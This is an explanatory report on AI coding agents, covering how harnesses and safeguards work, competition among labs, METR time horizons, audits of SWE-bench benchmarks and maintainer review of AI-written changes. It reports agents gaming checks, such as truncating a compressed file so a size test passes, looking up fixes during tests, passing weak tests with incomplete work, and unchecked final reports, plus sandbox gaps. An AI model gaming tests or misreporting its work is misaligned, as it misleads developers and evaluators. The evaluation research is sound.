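# Agentic coding tools and competition between frontier AI labs: reliability, safety and release caution

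## How coding agents work and why AI companies compete over them

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit a software project's files, run commands and react to the results. Shen (2026) traces the development of coding tools from autocomplete, such as GitHub Copilot, through assistants inside a code editor, such as Cursor, to systems that plan a change in several steps and carry it out themselves. Autocomplete changed code only when the programmer accepted a suggestion, whereas an agent acts on the files directly and the programmer often looks at the result only afterwards.

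Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell coding agents. They also use them to build their next models, so a lead in coding can increase sales and speed up research.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop accepts the discount code SAVE10 but rejects save10. A customer complains, and someone on the team files an issue, a written report of the fault, in the project's tracker. A developer opens a coding agent in the project's folder and asks it to fix the issue without changing the database.

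The model receives much more than that request, because the software around it, called the harness, first assembles a long text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what this text contains in Codex, OpenAI's agent: general instructions, a list of tools, a description of which folders and networks the agent can access, any standing rules the user has written, the current folder and, finally, the request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "search every file for the word discount". The model doesn't run the search itself. The harness runs it, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model for another reply.

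For the discount bug, the search finds a function that compares the typed code with the stored ones. The next tool call reads that file, and another edits it so that capitalization no longer matters. Then the agent runs the project's tests. One fails, say because the invoice page uses a separate comparison, and the error output goes back into the text. The agent makes a second edit, and the tests pass. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence for its own agent, divided into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. This fix might take eight or ten tool calls, though Bolin says a single turn could involve hundreds.

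The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as a report that checkout now accepts codes regardless of capitalization and that all tests pass. The model generates this report like any other text, and the loop Bolin describes has no step that compares it with the commands that actually ran. A developer who wants to be sure about the tests has to look at the test output.

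Finally, the agent or the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and decides whether to merge it into the main version.

### The harness and its safeguards

Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The distinction matters for interpreting test results because each score measures a model in a particular harness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, moved its tests to different software in January 2026. Of the five models it tested in both setups, two did significantly better in the old one, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

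Most of the safeguards are also in the harness. The most familiar is the permission prompt, a request for the user's approval before the agent acts. In Claude Code's manual mode, a prompt appears before every file edit and shell command. In its auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable ones) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. In recent versions, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions. An agent that stops at every step saves little time, but the developer with the discount bug may now see no prompts at all, so the developer's protection depends heavily on how often the classifier is wrong.

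A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, systems and networks an agent can reach. It may restrict less than a user expects. The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. An agent could therefore have no network access in its shell and still reach a company database through another tool.

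Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that users can undo mistakes, but those copies cannot restore a database or reverse a deployment. The agent can also lose instructions during a long session, because the text that the harness sends to the model grows with every step, and the harness replaces it with a summary when it nears the model's limit. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost at that point, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file. An instruction such as "Don't change the database" could be lost this way if the user typed it only once, at the start of the session.

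Human review comes last. A maintainer who reads a pull request sees the lines that changed, but not the commands the agent ran while working.

### Four questions about the result

Whether an agent did a good job is really four questions, and the evidence on them comes from different places.

Automated tests can check whether code works, including hidden tests that grade the code but that the agent is not meant to see. Most coding benchmarks measure only whether the code works, and the standard ones have flaws even in measuring that.

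A careful maintainer would send back the discount fix if it duplicated a function that the project already has for cleaning up codes, even if it passed every test.

A fix can work and still violate the agent's instructions. The agent could have fixed the bug by rewriting all the stored codes in the database. The shop would work and the code might be well written, but the developer had ruled out that change.

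The agent might harm something outside the task. For example, it could empty a folder to make room for a test run and delete the only copy of the shop's product photos. No instruction would have forbidden this, and the pull request would not show it.

A model can improve quickly on one of these and hardly at all on another.

### The products and the money

Claude Code runs on Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's Codex is a family of products (a command-line tool, a cloud service and an editor extension) that share one harness and normally run on OpenAI's models. Google's tools include Gemini CLI, a command-line tool, and Antigravity, an editor built around agents. Both came out in 2025 and rely mainly on Google's Gemini models. Cursor, by contrast, offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alongside some of its own, so it competes with the companies that supply it.

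Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter. These figures cover the whole company, not just coding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still calls the third quarter a disappointment, largely because users disliked several Claude releases while OpenAI's Astra impressed them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, having the second-best model for a few months directly hurts sales, which gives a lab a strong reason to release its next model soon.

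AI labs also use their own coding agents. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) takes its headline from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. According to Infobae's October report on the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. These figures don't show that Claude did 90% of the engineering or that engineers achieved 45 times as much, because code is easy to produce in bulk and people still direct and review the work. They do show that Anthropic depends on Claude to write its code, so any recurring fault in that code can now pass directly into the software Anthropic uses to build and run its models.

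Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI systems improve AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of agents' progress. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It does not measure how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

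METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the average of the successful times (a geometric mean) as the task's length. It runs each model six times on every task, checks suspicious runs for cheating, which can distort the estimate, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

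p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

In March 2025 the leading model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months.

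The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the earlier analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates are weakest for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that a tenfold increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This objection applies mostly to the early part of the trend, since the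 relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular above half an hour.

### Why 50% success is not dependability

METR uses a 50% success rate because it is much easier to measure accurately than a 99% horizon, even though an employer would not keep a programmer whose work failed half the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The 50% horizon also works well for comparing models.

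The 50% horizon is of little help in deciding when to rely on a model. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) passes on METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Putting both into the formula above gives roughly nine minutes for 90% success and half a minute for 99%. These two results are extrapolations, and the nine minutes fall within the 2-to-30-minute range in which Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models. They only illustrate how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

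The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of around its horizon length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart in advance could depend on it for some jobs, but the horizon doesn't show which tasks belong to which group. An unfixed bug and a wiped disk also count equally as failures. Of the four questions about the discount fix, the horizon covers only whether the code works.

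Agents do worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, time horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may arise because METR times people who are new to the project, and an insider's two-hour job could take a newcomer a day, but this seems unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Real tasks are also vaguer than benchmark tasks, and no automatic check marks them right or wrong. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models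 on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. Similarly, in METR's November tests, models designed evaluations for its staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### System cards and safety frameworks

Two kinds of company document matter for decisions about release. When a developer releases a model, it reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card. A safety framework contains the developer's published general rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before it trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. Developers write both documents themselves, and some frameworks have clauses that depend on what competitors do.

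Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold directly relevant to coding agents. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own research work is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

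That judgement rests on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusual access to the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain. The range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the threshold is still some way off. Outsiders can do little to narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

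## Two standard coding benchmarks and why OpenAI stopped recommending them

Whether the code runs correctly is the easiest of the four questions about an agent's work to test automatically. For about two years, most AI companies measured this with SWE-bench or one of its descendants. OpenAI reported its scores on SWE-bench Verified until February 2026, when it dropped that benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July. It made both decisions after finding that many of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

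### How a SWE-bench task works

Suppose the discount bug were in a public project on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. A user reports the bug, a developer fixes it, and a maintainer merges the fix with a new test that enters save10 and checks for a discount. The project's history now contains everything needed for a benchmark task: a description of the problem, the code before the fix, a working solution (called the gold patch) and tests. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks of this kind from 12 Python projects. Willison (2026) reports in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that 850 of them come from the web framework Django.

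OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark is graded. The model gets the issue text and the old code, but not the tests. After the model changes the code, the benchmark runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and should pass if the bug is fixed. The second group passed on the old code and must still pass, which shows that the change broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

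The tests can reject a correct fix because the developer who wrote them already had a particular fix in mind. That developer might have put the discount fix in a new function called normalize_code and written a test that calls it by name. An agent that fixed the bug inside an existing function would fail that test, even though every customer's discount code would work.

OpenAI knew about such problems in 2024. It had software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described these as "verified to be non-problematic". *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) estimates that this kind of screening takes roughly $100 and an hour of work per task.

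### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

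In 49 of these, the tests were too strict. The tests for one task, from the code checker pylint, import a function named get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue. A solution without a function of that name crashes before the tests can check what it does. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description included only one of them while its tests covered all three. The remaining seven had other faults.

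The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. But a perfect programmer who failed only those 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time, which left almost no room to measure honest progress.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that benchmark problems or answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the fact that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that has memorized the original fix can therefore pass a test that would reject an equally good solution from a programmer who had never seen it. The 31 tasks make up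 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark score, slightly more than the top score had gained in six months, though OpenAI doesn't attribute all 31 solutions to memorization.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the answers, so where a model seemed to recall the most, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could recite details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the gist of a Django issue and the exact code change that fixed it.

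The Claude example is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude quoted word for word several lines that the fix deleted from the astronomy library Astropy. Those lines were already in the public code, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix.

A small experiment supports this reading. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine Verified tasks, five times each in separate sessions. On two Django tasks, which OpenAI had used as its examples for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, Claude wrote an identical patch all five times, within six seconds and with no analysis. On the Astropy task, it worked through the problem and its solutions varied. Nine tasks are too few to estimate how common this is, but they suggest that a model can recite parts of a project when prompted and still solve a task in that project by reasoning. If so, OpenAI's recitation test detects exposure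 but doesn't measure how much that exposure raised the model's score.

### SWE-bench Pro and the July 2026 audit

The data company Scale AI had released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes its tasks as harder, more varied and resistant to contamination. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, and each issue comes with a list of requirements so that agents don't have to guess the names the tests expect. OpenAI questioned models and found less memorization of SWE-bench Pro than of Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix for a Pro task.

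*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a critical LessWrong post published one day after OpenAI recommended the new benchmark, reports an audit of 100 random tasks, carried out with Claude's help. The most common problem was that the tests barely checked the requested feature. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the "is not one of" operator mistakenly worked like "is one of". The benchmark uses tests from before the project fixed this, so an agent that implemented the operator correctly would fail.

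OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents built on Codex then inspected each flagged task inside its repository and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the count of broken tasks at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

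It sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify, such as the name of a function.
- Underspecified prompts omit something that the hidden tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, in which the prompt calls for one space and the hidden test expects two.

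The engineers and the agents differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the figure of 249 could be too low. The filter seems most likely to have missed tasks with low-coverage tests, because an incomplete solution that passes looks like a success.

### What a score of 80.3% could mean

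The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the 80.3% was the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about 587 passes out of 731. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound. Even if Fable 5 solved all of those, at least 105 of its passes were on broken tasks. If the agents' lower count of 200 is right, at least 56 were.

Some of those passes may reflect good work, because complete solutions also pass weak tests. In other cases the agent may have left out half the feature, and the tests didn't cover the missing part. It may have remembered a function name from the original fix, or chosen the same name as the original developer by chance, which is plausible when a project has clear naming habits. Or it may have cheated by looking up the fix during the test, for which there is separate evidence.

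The flaws can also lower a score, since strict tests and missing requirements make correct solutions fail. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger. Fable 5's success rate on the 482 sound tasks could be anywhere from 70%, if it passed all 249 broken tasks and only 338 sound ones, to 100%, if it passed just 105 broken tasks. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wider than the gaps that companies advertise between leading models.

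Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without labels for each task. In 2024, it had released its reviewers' annotations for the whole SWE-bench test set. A list of the broken tasks would let anyone with a model's results on each task recalculate its score.

### Checking the solutions one at a time

OpenAI audited whether each task was fair. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, instead checked whether each solution that passed had done what the task asked. Their system, TestJack, uses one agent to read the task and the solution, look for a requirement that the solution seems to violate, and write a new test for it. The test counts only if the gold patch passes it and the solution being checked fails it. A second agent then confirms that the task called for that behavior, because the gold patch also contains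 incidental choices, and a solution shouldn't fail for making different ones.

Of 4,487 passing solutions from recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, TestJack rejected 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Rejected | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
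| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

The first two rows can be compared fairly because both come from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same harness. Verified lets far less bad work through than Pro. Its main faults are overly strict tests and contamination, whereas Pro has a serious problem with weak tests, as the LessWrong post had said in February.

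The corrected rates can only be lower than the originals, because TestJack checks only solutions that passed and so cannot restore credit to correct ones that failed. The exact percentages also depend on how strictly one reads a task. A version of the system that uses less compute reuses each new test on every other solution to the same task. It rejected 1,863 solutions on three of the benchmarks, against 1,265 for the full version, and only about half of its rejections matched the full version's. Yao and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to ambiguous prompts. The judge throughout is another language model, GPT-5.5, so 34.4% is best treated as a rough estimate.

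Some of the rejected solutions, though, are hard to defend under any interpretation. In one DeepSWE task, the tests checked that a compressed file was smaller than another. An agent cut off the end of its file, which made it smaller but unreadable.

### OpenAI's interest, and whether the rankings survive

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits, and it decides which ones to examine and when. It stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, about a month after a model from its main rival took a clear lead on it. These are good reasons to want the task labels, but not to reject the finding. The LessWrong audit criticized Pro while OpenAI was still recommending it, and the TestJack researchers, at three American universities, later found serious faults too. The February audit also reflected badly on OpenAI's own model.

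Companies probably keep publishing scores they doubt largely because of competition. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk on the SWE-bench Pro score to warn of evidence of memorization, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Both still published the scores, since leaving them out would have made it easy for rivals to draw an unfavorable comparison. OpenAI also uses such results in its deployment and safety decisions, where a test that wrongly fails a model could hide a capability that calls for stronger safeguards.

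The better defense of a noisy benchmark is that it can still rank models correctly if its broken tasks help or hurt every model equally, even though the percentages are wrong. This is convincing for large differences, because no plausible set of flaws would explain the whole gap between a model that scores 23% and one that scores 80%.

It is much less convincing when models' scores are close, as in the comparisons companies advertise. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran several models on SWE-bench Pro in the same harness. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scores 50.5%. The companies' own figures put GPT-5.4 ahead, 57.7% to 53.4%. Contamination can also change a ranking, since companies train on different data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 39% on Pro and zero on the newer DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE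 blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. DeepSWE is also harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

### The replacements

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, was among the first successors to catch on. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, adopted DeepSWE in place of SWE-bench Pro for its coding and general indices. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch for 91 open-source projects, and the solutions were never added to those projects, so models had no public fix to memorize. The agents have no internet access. The tests check what the program does, regardless of how its functions are named.

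These measures address contamination and strict tests, yet TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing solutions on DeepSWE. This is probably because its tasks are long and have many requirements, and a test that accepts any correct design is harder to make complete. SWE-Marathon, a set of even longer projects, combines hidden tests, comparison with a reference program and checks for shortcuts, according to AI Engineer. It had the highest rejection rate, though TestJack covered only two of its tasks.

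FrontierCode, which the company Cognition released in June 2026, has the most elaborate safeguards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. Because working code is often not good enough to merge, the maintainers set both requirements for merging a change and a scored list of quality criteria. They checked for weak tests by trying to pass them with a deliberately bad solution, and for overly strict tests by writing a valid solution unlike the original. Where solutions can reasonably differ, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording that the agent chose. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* takes a similar approach, with short, natural instructions and an agent that writes tests to suit each solution.

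Lu and colleagues report far fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro. But Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't repeat the kind of audit that exposed Pro's flaws. Cognition also has a commercial interest of its own because it sells a coding agent, Devin.

By September 2026, OpenAI's main coding table no longer included SWE-bench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports DeepSWE scores of 74.1% for Astra, 73.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 73.7% for Claude Opus 5. These gaps are smaller than the 0.9 points that one task is worth, so the three models are effectively tied, and DeepSWE had stopped separating the leading models within months of its release. The same table shows much larger differences on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with scores of 57.9% for Astra, 52.6% for Opus 5 and 19.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

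The most recent comparison, from November, is in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also has no SWE-bench row. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. FrontierCode grades the quality of each change and gives zero to any a maintainer would refuse to merge, so these scores aren't comparable with SWE-bench pass rates.

On FrontierSWE v2, the same four models score 69.9%, 62.3%, 65.5% and 61.2%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the benchmark consists of 34 projects on which agents work for up to 20 hours each, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language or decoding speech from brain recordings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) says a benchmark must resemble the work someone wants the agent to do, in addition to meeting the usual requirements of unseen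 tasks and sound tests. Few developers decode brain recordings, so a company choosing a tool to fix discount codes would learn more by trying the agents on its own old bugs.

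## What software maintainers decided about AI-written changes that passed tests

Passing tests doesn't show that an agent's code is fit to keep, so a developer who tries an agent on old bugs still has to judge that. METR asked maintainers of real projects to review agents' code. Its researchers Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush reported in March 2026 that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after allowing for how often maintainers reject human work.

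### How the review worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

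The code came from test runs that Epoch AI had already done. METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue, so that maintainers could review it on GitHub as usual. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a change, though they may sometimes have guessed. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable. METR told them to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

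The main analysis counts every change that failed the automated tests as rejected. As a check, maintainers also reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those issues.

### Why 34% counts as 50%

Maintainers differ in their standards, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad. To measure this, METR mixed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged in with the AI-written ones. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human-written changes.

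METR treats that 68% as the ceiling and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's changes for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automated scores stay the same, because all the human changes pass the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points above their adjusted maintainer scores (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points above their unadjusted ones. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Using the unadjusted figure, maintainers would have merged about 39 of every 100 AI-written changes that passed the tests, compared with 68 of every 100 human ones.

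The 68% is uncertain because it is based on 47 changes, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. With sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between 16 and 30 points, still well above zero.

Many of the human changes that maintainers rejected were nearly good enough. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to mergeable. When METR applied that looser standard to the models too, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the gap came from AI-written changes that needed only minor work.

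### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes had poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't properly fix the issue.

Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. They accepted hardly any more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them and was rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

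Some of these faults are much more serious than others. A maintainer can deal with a badly named variable in one comment, but a change that only seems to fix a bug may reach users.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. GPT-5's was 39 minutes according to the tests and 2 minutes according to the maintainers. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's issues cover a narrow range of lengths, but they show how much a horizon depends on whether tests or maintainers judge success.

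### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

Test scores also rose faster than maintainer scores, by 9.6 points a year. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It drops to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that led the field at release. The results for each project disagree even on its direction:

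| Project | Average gap (points) | Yearly growth of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 |
| All three | 24.2 | 9.6 |

A gap appears in every project, but five models are too few to show whether it is widening.

### How far the study's limits weaken it

The agents had no chance to revise their work, and this limitation matters most for the size of the gap. Human contributors usually get comments and try again, and the 47 human changes had already been through that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems.

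People often complete agents' pull requests themselves. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that only 54.1% of 3,940 pull requests from four agents consisted entirely of commits, or saved sets of changes, by the agent. A person had probably contributed to most of the others, although agents don't always mark their commits. Much of METR's gap may therefore represent extra work for people, with the agent still saving them some time.

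The private copies of the projects couldn't run automated checks. In a live project, a formatting check would send trivial faults back to the agent before any maintainer saw them, so the lack of checks probably makes the gap look larger than it would be in practice. Maintainers also had to judge whether a change broke other code by reading it.

The age of the issues could bias the results in either direction. A maintainer who recognized a fix from years ago might have accepted it more readily, which would raise the human baseline and lower the models' adjusted scores. The original fixes may have been in the training data, which would make the models' changes more likely to pass the tests and be accepted by maintainers.

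Relying on a single benchmark is a problem if its tests reject correct fixes, and METR's small check may have understated how often they do. The check found one wrongly rejected fix in 27 issues, but OpenAI's February audit found 75 tasks whose tests could reject correct fixes, far more than METR's result would suggest. Even if every model had failed all 75 tasks, and maintainers would have accepted those attempts as often as they accepted changes that passed, the adjusted gap would still be about 16 points.

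The issues were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. In August 2025, METR examined an agent's work on 18 larger tasks from two large projects, where the human changes averaged over 500 lines. The agent often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. This evidence is weaker because METR's own staff did the review, but it gives no reason to think agents do better on big changes.

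Finally, several generations of models have followed Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. The study is still good evidence that test scores overstate how much code is ready to merge, but it can't show how large the gap is for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% on FrontierCode, which also grades fitness to merge, suggests that the problem persists.

### What happens to agents' code after the merge

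Newer studies follow code that real projects accepted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examines 26,283 merged pull requests and how often projects reverted (undid) them within 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The revert rates for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

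This doesn't contradict METR's result, since maintainers had already filtered out the changes they didn't want. Reverts also reflect only serious faults, and nobody would revert the discount fix, for example, over a duplicated function.

The same study found that, relative to the size of the original change, files changed by Claude Code had less follow-up activity than files changed by people, with a median of 0.5 against 5.3. Most of that advantage disappears when follow-up activity is not divided by the size of the change. The division favors an agent that writes long changes, because the same number of later commits is spread over more lines.

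*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares how earlier studies measured what happens to agents' code after it is merged. Some track single lines and others whole files or pull requests, and some combine data from agents that may differ as much as Codex and Devin. One of these studies found that projects removed agents' code at about the same rate as human code but corrected it at a 49% higher rate. Another found that people do about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files, mostly to extend features, whereas changes to human-written files are most often bug fixes.

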